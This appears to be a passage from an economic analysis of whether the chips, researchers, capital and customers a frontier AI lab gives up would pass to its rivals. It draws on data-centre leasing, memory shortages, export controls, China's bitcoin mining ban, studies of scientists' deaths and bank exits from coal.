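In mid-2025 Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Crusoe began discussing an expansion of a data centre in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 gigawatts to about 2. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one nuclear reactor.) The Business Times' *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre* reports that the talks collapsed over financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its needs. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, didn't want its rival AMD to supply the chips for the site, so it paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and tried to help recruit Meta as a tenant. Microsoft eventually agreed to lease a site there with about 700 megawatts of capacity, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*.

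OpenAI wasn't limiting its computing capacity, though this looks like complete reuse. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reports that the companies had never finalised the expansion lease and that OpenAI put the capacity at other sites, so it gave up a location without reducing its total. Oracle called the coverage of Abilene false. Power for the expansion was also about a year away, and Nvidia would be selling a better generation of chips by then.

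Some sites don't find a tenant. Collins (2026), in *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan*, reports that Crusoe paused a plan for a data centre in Wyoming after failing to win customers including Google. A lab that drops out before construction starts may therefore leave no computing capacity for a rival to use.

Computing that is already running can change hands more easily. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a deal in which xAI, now part of SpaceX, rents Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about as much computing power as 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the unit Epoch AI uses to compare chips. That is about half of what xAI used at the end of 2025 and a quarter of what Anthropic used. xAI still planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents. SiliconANGLE's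 *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) describes another possible lease between frontier developers.

All these cases require somebody to end a lease or offer space. A lab that paused training but kept paying its rent would free no computing capacity for its rivals.

### Why chip makers would not cut production at first

A lab's decision to buy less computing affects factories through several other companies. The lab rents from a cloud company, which buys servers full of chips from a designer such as Nvidia, which orders parts from manufacturers. Other customers may be waiting at each step.

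An AI chip has three main inputs: logic wafers, which do the calculations; high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data; and advanced packaging, which joins the two. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the wafers and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. TSMC then expanded, and memory became a tighter limit than packaging.

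SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that it had effectively sold all its memory through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026). Contracts with 14 large customers, some lasting five years, cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports from the same call that customers want more than twice what the company can supply. The contracts include deposits and an agreed price range.

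Suppose manufacturers can make 100 units of memory and customers want 200. If a lab whose chips need 10 of those 200 units stops buying, customers still want 190 and manufacturers still make 100. Other buyers take everything the lab would have received, so the input reuse share is 100 percent.

The true ratio of demand to supply may be smaller than two to one, because customers who expect to receive half of what they ask for have a reason to ask for more. SK Hynix also benefits when investors believe in a long shortage. But rising prices are also evidence of a shortage. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent that year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. If one of them left, prices would probably fall, and some buyers who had given up would return.

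Capacity that a lab gives up might not go to another AI company. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC has been reallocating scarce capacity as large customers change their orders. Nvidia and Apple still dominate, while Amazon's chip division has gained capacity. The four AI chip designers used only about 11 percent of the most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, and most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. A wafer that an AI lab no longer needs could therefore end up in a phone. Memory and packaging are less likely to go to other uses, because almost all of their output goes into AI chips.

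Chip designers can also respond to a memory shortage by using less memory in each chip. Some of SK Hynix's customers plan to stack eight layers of memory instead of twelve so that a limited supply goes further. If a lab's departure eased the shortage, designers might use some of the freed memory to restore the extra layers, which would give rivals better chips but fewer additional ones.

### What happens to later orders

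Over several years, manufacturers can build less if they expect less demand. NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* reports that TSMC sent a team to the United States to judge demand for itself by checking cloud companies' progress on data centres and power supplies. If a large lab stopped expanding and its cloud companies cut their plans, TSMC could delay a factory. But the additional factory it announced in October 2026 for its 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced, will not start mass production until the first half of 2028. 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC kept its investment plan for 2026 at $60 billion to $64 billion. Much of that money will affect output only after 2026.

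Packaging can adjust sooner. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) puts the wait for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more. That is still longer than the 5.7 months a typical shale company takes to go from a rig's arrival to first oil.

A lab's existing chips also become less important as the industry grows. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 11 percent of the AI computing capacity then in operation. World capacity roughly tripled in 2025. If it tripled twice more, OpenAI's 2025 chips would make up little more than 1 percent of it. Over five years, a lab's departure would matter mainly through the chips it would have ordered and the factories built to make them.

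The size of this effect depends on elasticities that are much less certain for AI chips than for oil. With an invented demand elasticity of −1, a supply elasticity of 0.1 over the first two years gives an input reuse share of 91 percent. If the supply elasticity rises to 1.5 over a longer period, the share falls to 40 percent, and manufacturers never make the other 60 percent of the chips the lab would have bought.

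Forecasts differ on how long the first period will last. SK hynix (2026) expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030, in which case reuse could stay close to 100 percent for several years. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expects too much computing capacity and falling prices by 2027 or 2028, according to The Decoder. Some freed capacity could then stand idle, and manufacturers would cut back sooner. Microsoft is also waiting to rent cheap capacity, so it would be an obvious customer for whatever a lab gave up.

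### How much reaches frontier training

The share of freed computing that reaches frontier labs depends partly on how much of the world's computing they already use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing, owned or rented, the five largest frontier developers used in December 2025. The last column divides these estimates by 16 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI's rough figure for all the AI computing then in operation.

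| Developer | Computing used (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Together the five labs used about 38 percent of the world total. That total is uncertain because chips take time to install. The figure of 16 million assumes a three-month delay between sale and use. With a six-month delay, the total would be 12 million and the five labs' share would be 51 percent.

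If OpenAI closed and its computing went to other users in proportion to what they already had, the other four labs would get about 31 percent. The rest would go to uses such as choosing which posts people see on Instagram, serving cloud customers, and training and running smaller companies' models.

But a fast-growing company is more likely to want spare chips. OpenAI quadrupled its computing in 2025 while the world total tripled, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably growing even faster. If the other four labs quadrupled their computing in a year while total computing outside OpenAI tripled, they would account for 46 percent of that growth. On that basis, they would take 46 percent of OpenAI's chips.

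Labs don't use all their chips for building new models, either. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing for research and training and about half to run models for customers. If its rivals divided the extra chips the same way, between 15 and 23 percent of what OpenAI gave up would go to their research and training. Much of that would go to experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the rest to final training runs.

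How rivals would divide the chips they received between training and answering requests depends on what the lab gives up. If OpenAI closed, its customers would move to rivals, who would need more chips to answer their requests. If it cancelled one training run but kept serving its customers, rivals could train with all the chips they received. Under the higher estimate, they would receive 46 percent of the chips freed by the cancellation.

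Competition from existing models is strong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A lab does not control all the computing that runs its models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which may add about 25 percent to the computing that OpenAI's models use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may be unable to redirect such computing to research. If OpenAI withdrew its models, Microsoft would keep the chips and could run another company's models on them.

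These percentages are averages, and a particular block of chips can go entirely to one rival, as Colossus 1 did. They could also change quickly. In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's computing, grow a third faster than the total, and have about 80 percent within five years. Manufacturers might by then respond to a lab's departure by building fewer chips, but frontier labs would compete for most of the chips that remained. With a reuse share of 40 percent and frontier labs as 80 percent of the other buyers, they would take 32 percent of what the lab gave up, almost the same as in the first estimate for OpenAI.

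### When export controls removed Chinese buyers

American export controls provide a real case of buyers leaving the market. China was a major buyer of high-bandwidth memory in 2024, and Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million units there in December alone, worth about $1.4 billion. A new round of controls then closed off the Chinese market, and by the second half of 2025 the four American chip designers were taking nearly all the world's supply.

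The memory manufacturers found other customers within a year, as the reuse formula predicts when supply is tight. We can't tell from this case how much the controls added to American chip designers' purchases, because American demand was rising fast at the same time. The designers might have outbid some Chinese customers even without the controls. But the memory was still used, and it went to companies building the chips that frontier labs use.

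How much of the lost supply China replaced depends mainly on how many chips it made at home, took from stockpiles, smuggled in, and rented in other countries. The large shipment in December 2024 suggests that Chinese companies were stockpiling, though one month's shipments don't prove it.

Estimates of China's computing capacity differ partly because they cover different channels. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* includes chips made by the Chinese company Huawei and the weaker chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with the export rules, but it leaves out smuggled chips. It also assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so computing that a Chinese developer rents from a foreign company does not count toward China's total. The estimate measures who owns the chips, but it understates how much computing Chinese developers can use.

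A replacement rate can depend heavily on which sources are counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that export controls deprive China of 100 units of computing a year, and Chinese companies make 30 more units at home, smuggle in 20 and rent 15 abroad. Counting only domestic chips gives a replacement rate of 30 percent, and counting all three sources gives 65 percent. If companies also use 10 units from a stockpile, the rate for the first year is 75 percent, but it falls back once the stockpile runs out.

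Researchers also have to estimate what would have happened without the controls. If Huawei would have made 15 of those 30 extra units anyway, only the other 15 count as replacement, and the three-channel rate drops from 65 to 50 percent. Researchers who agree on the number of chips in China could still disagree about this estimate. The controls may also have limited the domestic response, because Chinese AI chips need memory too.

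Chinese companies are still trying to secure supplies that the controls allow. Korea JoongAng Daily cites local reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance want long-term contracts with Samsung and SK Hynix for server memory, some running until 2035.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

In 2021 China, then one of the largest centres of bitcoin mining, banned the practice. Miners run specialised computers that compete to add records to the bitcoin network, and the winners receive new coins and fees. The total reward stays about the same no matter how many computers take part. When Chinese miners switched off their machines, each remaining miner could expect a larger share of the reward, so mining became more attractive elsewhere.

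For this reason, Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024), in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans*, argue that mining should eventually recover to its old level unless a ban permanently lowers the price of bitcoin. This amounts to a leakage rate of 100 percent. Mining can recover fully because the ban leaves the machines intact and their owners can ship them abroad. The fixed total reward would not be enough by itself. If the number of active machines fell by 1 percent, the reward for each would rise by about 1 percent, a demand elasticity of −1. If the supply of mining were only as elastic as the supply of oil, leakage would be about 30 percent.

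Ibañez and colleagues write that the ban largely moved mining to nearby Kazakhstan, where electricity was cheaper and the rules were looser. They report that electricity consumption rose 7.4 percent in the first nine months after the ban, that Kazakhstan became the world's second-largest mining centre, and that power cuts followed. In their model, they assume that Kazakhstan later lost half its share because of its own restrictions and that China kept 15 percent of world mining despite the ban. Some mining therefore stayed in China illegally, and some may have had to move twice.

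The effect on emissions depends on where the machines went. Before the ban, Sang and colleagues predicted that it would cut emissions by 0.2 percent if Chinese mining spread across other countries in proportion to their existing shares, and raise them by 4.4 percent if miners went where energy and shipping costs made moving most profitable. Neither figure measures what happened after the ban.

Ibañez and colleagues prefer the proportional method because miners' existing locations reflect things that are hard to model, such as regulation and access to off-grid power. They add that machines last only two to five years, so the cost of moving old ones soon matters less than where companies send new ones. They conclude that a ban in a country with clean electricity can raise global emissions, just as closing a field of cleaner oil can.

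### Why a training cluster is harder to move

Mining machines can run in shipping containers, sometimes off the power grid, and they need few staff. They can only mine, so anyone who buys a used one will probably mine with it, whereas a chip from an AI lab has many possible uses.

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. They need fast connections, a large and steady power supply, and cooling. Cold weather in early 2026 disrupted liquid cooling at Abilene and took several buildings offline for days. The chips can be shipped abroad, but they are useful only in a suitable building with enough power.

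*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt data center in each of ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay costs the data center about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, while doubling the electricity price costs it $441 million. A company therefore has more reason to worry about waiting for power than about paying a high price for it.

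Typical times from project approval to running chips were 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The estimates are uncertain and leave out early planning and land permits. The fastest projects take much less time. For example, OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts at Abilene running in 13 months.

Chips make up most of the investment in a data centre and cost much the same everywhere. They usually arrive at the end of construction, so a company can redirect an order to another country before installation. If a national law discouraged AI development, companies could send their next chips abroad, but they would have to find sites with power. The United States had about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025, and other countries could not quickly build enough data centres to absorb it.

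These obstacles would slow leakage from a national law. They would slow it much less when a single lab holds back, because the lab's cloud company can rent the same data center to a rival without moving any chips.

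## Researchers and capital that a lab gives up

A lab that stops building a model needs fewer researchers and less of investors' money. As with chips, how much of either reaches its rivals depends on whether total supply can change, where the freed researchers and money go, and how much a rival gets out of them. Unlike chips, researchers can refuse a job, and they work better with some colleagues than with others. Money moves far more easily than researchers do, although coal companies have found that lost funding isn't always easy to replace.

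### Research budgets and scientists' pay

Few people can do any particular kind of specialised research, and training more takes years. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) uses American survey data on wages to study the effect of increases in government research spending. Most research spending goes on salaries, and employers could not find many extra scientists to hire, so a significant fraction of the new money went into higher pay. The effect was especially strong in defence-related fields, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

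*Rerouting the Pork Barrel* reports that Goolsbee also found a large effect on the pay of electrical and mechanical engineers, but that engineers in fields with little defence work, such as mining and civil engineering, didn't get the same rises. A general shortage of engineers should have raised their pay too.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how much research government spending produces may be 30 to 50 percent too high. On that estimate, a programme credited with 130 to 150 units of extra research would have produced 100. Companies that received no government money also had to pay more for the same scientists, so they did less research.

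The same process can work in reverse when a lab leaves. Suppose 1,000 people know how to train frontier models and one lab employs 200 of them. The lab closes, and the other employers keep their payroll budgets unchanged. If pay falls by 20 percent, those budgets cover all 1,000 people, so the other employers hire everyone the lab let go.

Employers rarely cut pay that sharply, so rivals would more likely stop raising their offers and fill their vacancies sooner. Some researchers would also take jobs at banks or software companies instead of frontier labs. Over several years, lower pay would attract fewer students and reduce the total supply of researchers. The supply of AI researchers may also be more elastic than that of aeronautical engineers, since physicists and mathematicians can retrain for AI.

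### Where AI researchers go

AI labs have competed fiercely for experienced staff. In June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had a reason to exaggerate a rival's offers, and Meta's chief technology officer disputed that such offers were widespread. But some senior people did move, including Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT. He left OpenAI that summer and became chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence lab. If labs bid this much for people who already have jobs, they would probably hire many of the researchers a closing lab let go.

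Some researchers who leave a lab start companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist, later started Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, once its chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab. So a lab's closure could create new competitors as well as strengthen existing ones. But a new company needs time to raise money and rent chips, and it may never reach the frontier, so it would add much more to a five-year replacement rate than to a one-year rate.

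Some researchers would refuse to work for a rival. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, criticised OpenAI as well, so he seems unlikely to take a job there. But individual resignations don't show how many people would refuse, because many who object to a rival are content at their own lab and would reveal their objection only if that lab closed.

The share of researchers who would refuse to join a rival probably differs between labs. Amodei's account of recruits won over by Anthropic's safety practices suggests that some people chose the company because of them. If so, closing Anthropic would send fewer researchers to rivals than closing a lab whose staff cared mainly about pay. This supports the view that Anthropic would be hard to replace and weakens the claim that its work adds little to the total.

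A researcher's refusal to join a rival lab matters less if the rival can hire someone almost as good. Suppose a lab closes and releases 200 researchers, of whom 50 refuse to work at another frontier lab and 150 join rivals. If each of the 150 is 80 percent as productive as before, rivals gain the equivalent of 120 researchers, or 60 percent of what the lab gave up. If the rivals would have filled 30 of those jobs anyway, with equally good candidates who now go elsewhere, the closure would add 120 hires and 96 researchers' worth of work. These numbers are invented, but someone could collect real ones by recording where each member of a closed team worked a year later and comparing that with normal turnover.

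### Sudden deaths in the life sciences

Counting the people who move does not show how much a rival gains from each of them. Economists have learned something about this from research groups that suddenly lost a leading scientist.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly, at an average age of 57. They began with 10,349 scientists who had won large grants, important prizes or many citations, then identified those who died between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. They excluded anyone whose colleagues could have expected the death, because those colleagues could have prepared for it.

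The 112 stars had worked with an average of 47 other medical school faculty members each, for a total of 5,267 pairs of star and collaborator. The researchers matched each collaborator with a similar scientist whose own eminent co-author had not died, and compared how the two groups' publications changed. After a star's death, collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. Across 47 collaborators, that loss equals the output of two to four average collaborators, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

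Azoulay and colleagues concluded that collaborators had lost a source of ideas. Output fell more for collaborators who worked on topics similar to the star's and for those whose star had attracted the most citations. If the main loss had been the star's labour, recent and close collaborators would have suffered most, but their output fell only slightly more than that of the others. The researchers also found no larger fall among people whose star had good connections at the main funding agency.

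The 5 to 8 percent loss describes only the damage to the people a scientist's death leaves behind. Researchers from a closed AI lab can take jobs elsewhere. If they scatter among five companies, each loses contact with many former colleagues and may suffer a similar loss. If one rival hires a whole team, most of those working relationships survive, and the rival may gain more than the team's own work because its existing staff gain a source of ideas. A calculation based on headcount could therefore be too high for a scattered lab and too low for one that moves together.

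### Outsiders who fill the gap

Other people may also take up a leader's subject. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied fields after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists, about half of whom died after a long illness. It identified the small fields in which each scientist had worked, using software that groups papers by subject from their titles, abstracts and keywords. It then compared these with similar fields whose leading scientist had not died.

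Collaborators published less in the affected fields, but other scientists published more. In an earlier version of their paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that papers by non-collaborators increased by 8.6 percent. The newcomers were mostly scientists from other fields, not rivals within the same one. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

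The researchers found little sign that stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Fewer entered where the star's former collaborators controlled funding or publication, and where the field had formed around a narrow set of techniques.

This differs from oil in two ways. The producers who replace a closed field's oil are usually already pumping or planning to, whereas the scientists who filled these gaps had been working on something else. Replacement oil is also nearly the same as the oil it replaces, but the newcomers' research took the field in a new direction. A count of papers would show how much of the lost research was replaced, but not the change in direction. In AI, that change could matter more than the quantity, because the new research might be safer or more dangerous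 than the old.

The 8.6 percent figure should not be applied to frontier AI. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields such as particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do nearly all the work. Training a frontier model is much closer to particle physics than to running a medium-sized biology lab. An outsider with a good idea can test it on a small model, so the comparison with biology works better for new training methods than for the largest models.

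### Losing people compared with losing buildings

Both studies of early deaths concern the loss of single scientists. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares two larger losses at German universities. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, mostly because they were Jewish, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings and equipment. Neither event resulted from a department's existing decline, so Waldinger could treat later changes in output as effects of the losses.

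When a department lost 10 percent of its scientists to dismissals, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations. Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment to bombing reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations. The damage from bombing faded, but the damage from the dismissals persisted in the long run.

This suggests that a lab could take far longer to rebuild a broken-up research group than a data centre. But Waldinger measured only what the German universities lost. Many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and kept working in other countries, so a worldwide replacement rate would have to include what they produced there, just as an estimate of how much a country's emissions cut reduces global emissions has to include leakage.

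Equipment also matters much more for frontier AI than it did for most research in the 1930s, and researchers and equipment are each less useful without the other. Suppose that doubling both a lab's researchers and its chips doubles its output, and that the two contribute equally. A rival that gains 25 percent more researchers but no extra chips then raises its output by about 12 percent, while one that gains 25 percent more of both raises it by 25 percent. So a lab that lets its researchers go but keeps using its chips to serve customers adds less than half as much to its rivals' output as it would by giving up both.

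The shares of a lab's researchers and chips that rivals reuse can't simply be added together, because the output rivals gain depends on which of the two they were short of. If rivals take 80 percent of the researchers and 30 percent of the chips, a rival with idle chips would benefit most from the researchers, while one whose staff were waiting for computing time would benefit most from the chips.

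### Banks that stopped lending to coal companies

Money ought to be the easiest input to replace, since one investor's dollar buys as much as another's. Bank loans to coal companies are a useful test, because many banks have limited them since the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, found 82 banks that had announced limits on coal financing by 2021. Banks with such policies had previously supplied about 60 percent of the industry's debt financing. Green and Vallee scored each policy by the share of a standard list of possible deals that it would rule out, and the scores varied widely. MUFG, a Japanese bank, scored 0.14. It refused to finance new coal power plants and mines that remove mountaintops. Barclays scored 0.93. It banned those as well as new coal mines and expansions, and planned to drop, in stages up to 2030,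 companies that earned more than 10 percent of their revenue from coal.

Lending might have fallen only because coal companies wanted to borrow less. The researchers therefore compared banks that dealt with the same company in the same year, and found that the banks with stricter policies had lent less. To measure the effect on each company's total borrowing, they looked at the banks it had relied on between 2009 and 2013, before the policies existed. A company was highly exposed if those banks later adopted strict policies.

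Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher issued about 20 percent less debt a year. In slides from later that year, Green and Vallee put the drop at about 15 percent. Banks without coal policies did not lend more to exposed companies, and the companies did not make up the difference by issuing shares. The slides show a small rise in borrowing from lenders other than banks, but it could be due to chance.

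After 2015, a power plant was 41 percent more likely to close in any given year if its owner's exposure to the policies was one standard deviation higher. The working paper version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimated that the policies had prevented about one gigaton of emissions by 2021, without subtracting emissions from the plants that replaced the lost electricity. The published version's estimate is 0.62 gigatons.

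CONSOL Energy, an American coal company, had a $400 million credit line from 14 lenders. When it came up for renewal, nine of them, including Citibank and JPMorgan Chase, withdrew a total of about $280 million. Four of the remaining lenders added about $39 million, and five new banks, most of them small, contributed $103 million. The company ended up with $260 million, so other lenders had replaced about half of what it lost. This is more substitution than the estimates for the whole industry show, so the example may not be typical.

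### When a withdrawal has no effect

Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) studied banks that had promised to limit lending to companies engaged in mountaintop-removal mining. They found no meaningful change in average lending or in mining, and suspected that banks had made the promises under pressure and to look greener. The result is little evidence of whether other lenders would have filled the gap, because on average the banks hardly reduced their lending.

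Green and Vallee describe another case, Operation Choke Point, in which the American Department of Justice pressed banks to stop serving certain businesses. Researchers found that borrowers replaced the lost loans completely. Green and Vallee attribute the difference from coal to the number of banks involved. Only a small number of banks withdrew under Choke Point, so borrowers could turn to many others, whereas most of the coal industry's lenders adopted policies restricting coal lending.

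Withdrawals can also be temporary. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Challenge of Credit Substitution* (2026), political pressure in the United States has led major banks and asset managers to leave climate alliances and drop pledges on fossil fuels. If those lenders return to financing coal, some of the projects they held back may only have been delayed.

### Selling shares in polluting companies

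Investors who sell their shares in polluting companies seem to have almost no effect. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how much a sale raises a company's cost of capital, the return it must offer investors. When ethical investors sell, the share price has to fall a little to attract other buyers, who can then expect a higher return. A company that has to offer a higher return will turn down some projects it would otherwise have funded.

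When some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, the rise in its cost of capital depends on how much of the market's money those investors hold, how many companies they avoid, and how closely those companies' returns follow the rest of the market. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that such investors hold less than 2 percent of American stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. Returns on large portfolios of clean and polluting companies move together so closely that most investors will swap one for the other for a tiny discount.

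With these values, the cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company raising $1 billion would have to offer investors about $44,000 more a year. Berk told Stanford Graduate School of Business, in *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, that an earlier estimate rose from 0.35 to 8 basis points with a trade group's much higher count of ethical investors. On $1 billion, that is still only $800,000 a year. Ethical investors would need to own more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect.

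Berk and van Binsbergen checked this against actual changes to an index of socially responsible companies. When the index adds or drops a company, funds that follow the index have to buy or sell the company's shares. The changes barely affected share prices or the cost of capital.

### Why loans and shares behave differently

When an investor sells shares on the stock market, another investor pays for them, and the company neither gains nor loses money. The sale affects the company only if it later issues new shares at a lower price. When a bank refuses to renew a loan, the company has to find the cash elsewhere straight away.

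Replacing a lender is also harder than replacing a shareholder. Anyone can buy a few shares in a large company without knowing much about it. A bank that lends hundreds of millions of dollars for a mine has to study the mine, the owner and the local market, which the company's existing banks have already done. Coal companies rely heavily on borrowing, so they can't easily wait for a new lender to do the same.

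Berk and van Binsbergen argue that even refusing new money rarely matters if the project is profitable, because plenty of other investors will fund it. Green and Vallee's evidence suggests this is wrong when most of the lenders who understand an industry leave together. But they don't show that a single bank's refusal would have had much effect, and the Choke Point result suggests it wouldn't. The share of funders who withdraw seems to matter at least as much as the kind of funding.

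Privately held AI developers raise money by selling new shares in funding rounds, and the money goes to the company. Refusing to join a round is therefore more like refusing a loan than selling a share. Buying shares from an AI lab's employees is closer to the stock market case, because the money goes to the employees. Whether other investors would replace one that stayed out of a round depends on how many have both the money and the interest. There may be hundreds for a $100 million round, but a $30 billion round would need investors who can each supply billions.

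### Would the money go to another AI lab?

The studies of coal and share sales start with an investor who withholds money from a company. A lab that holds back instead stops asking for money, so investors have to find another use for it. The formula for freed chips also applies to capital, where the supply elasticity is the percentage change in the money that investors offer when the expected return rises by one percent.

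The table uses an invented demand elasticity of −1 and assumes that the investors fund only AI labs.

| Supply elasticity of capital | Share replaced when an investor withdraws | Share other labs take when a lab stops raising money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |

The two columns must add up to 100 percent here because both describe the same market. If capital is plentiful, other investors quickly replace one that leaves. But rivals can then already raise almost all the money they want at the going rate, so a lab that stops raising money frees very little for them. If only a few investors fund AI, one that leaves is hard to replace, and most of the money a lab stops raising goes to other labs.

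An investor who says another fund would immediately take its place is assuming that capital is plentiful, while a lab that says its funding would go to a rival is assuming that capital is scarce, so they can't both be right. A rival might still raise more money after a lab closed because it expected to win the lab's customers, but that is part of the response through the market for models.

Capital for frontier AI may be scarce because many of its investors want a stake in that particular industry. If they can't buy shares in one leading lab, another leading lab may be the closest alternative, just as a portfolio of clean companies is a close substitute for a portfolio of polluting ones. By Berk and van Binsbergen's reasoning, a small discount or none would then be enough to move the money. Because there are only a handful of leading labs, a large part of the capital one gave up could reach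 the others.

Suppliers have an even stronger reason to keep their money in the industry. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Both companies had already invested in OpenAI. Nvidia makes money when any lab buys its chips, and at Abilene it had paid to keep a rival chip maker out. If Anthropic had turned down the investment, Nvidia would probably have looked for another customer that might spend the money on its chips.

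The extra money wouldn't necessarily produce an equal amount of extra AI. If memory makers have already sold everything they can produce for the next few years, a rival with another $10 billion can get more chips only by outbidding someone else. Much of the money would then go into higher chip prices and higher pay for researchers, similar to what happened with the research budgets that Goolsbee studied. It would help a rival that had less money than its competitors, but it could do little for the industry's total output until manufacturers expanded.

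A lab that stopped raising money would also stop bidding for chips and researchers, which would make them cheaper for everyone else. Treating the lab's chips, its staff and the money that had paid for them as three separate gains to rivals would count the same gain twice, since rivals can use the money only to buy things such as chips and staff.

Money can also flow directly from one lab to another. Anthropic, for example, pays rent for Colossus to SpaceX, xAI's parent company. If Anthropic stopped raising money and SpaceX agreed to end the lease, xAI could use the chips itself, but SpaceX would lose rent that might have paid for xAI's next data centre.

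## Customers who switch between unlike models

When an AI lab closes, its rivals can compete for its customers. A single leakage rate describes the effect of closing an oil field fairly well, because refineries can buy similar crude elsewhere at close to the same price. But a software company that loses its preferred AI model has to choose among products that differ in capability, price, safeguards and how well they work with its other tools. It may also trust only some developers with its data.

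Buyers evidently care about these differences. On OpenRouter, open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Yet Demirer and colleagues found that open models handled only about 25 to 45 percent of tokens in 2025. Needs also vary by task. The models people used for programming averaged 0.51 on the benchmark index, compared with 0.32 for translation. If a lab withdrew its most capable model, programmers would have far fewer good alternatives than translators.

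Applied to AI models, the oil formula gives leakage rates from 28 to 88 percent, depending on which estimate of the response to price is used. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of about −0.06. Combined with oil's supply elasticity, that gives 88 percent leakage. But the study compared different models, and better models tend to have both higher prices and more users, which hides part of the response to price. Demirer and colleagues got −0.55 when they compared open models without adjusting for quality, which gives 43 percent. Their estimate for companies serving the same model gives 28 percent. None of these three estimates measures how total use would respond if every price rose.

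### Following customers instead of prices

Economists who study mergers often deal with products that are only partly alike, such as cars or breakfast cereals. They use the *diversion ratio*, the share of customers leaving one product who go to a particular rival product. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, define it for a price rise:

diversion ratio from product 1 to product 2 = customers product 2 gains / customers product 1 loses

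If a car maker raises the price of one model and loses 100 buyers, 30 of whom buy a competitor's car, the diversion ratio to that car is 30 percent. If the two companies merged, the new owner would keep the profit from those 30 buyers and so have more reason to raise the price. As Conlon and Mortimer explain, the 2010 US merger guidelines relied on this kind of calculation.

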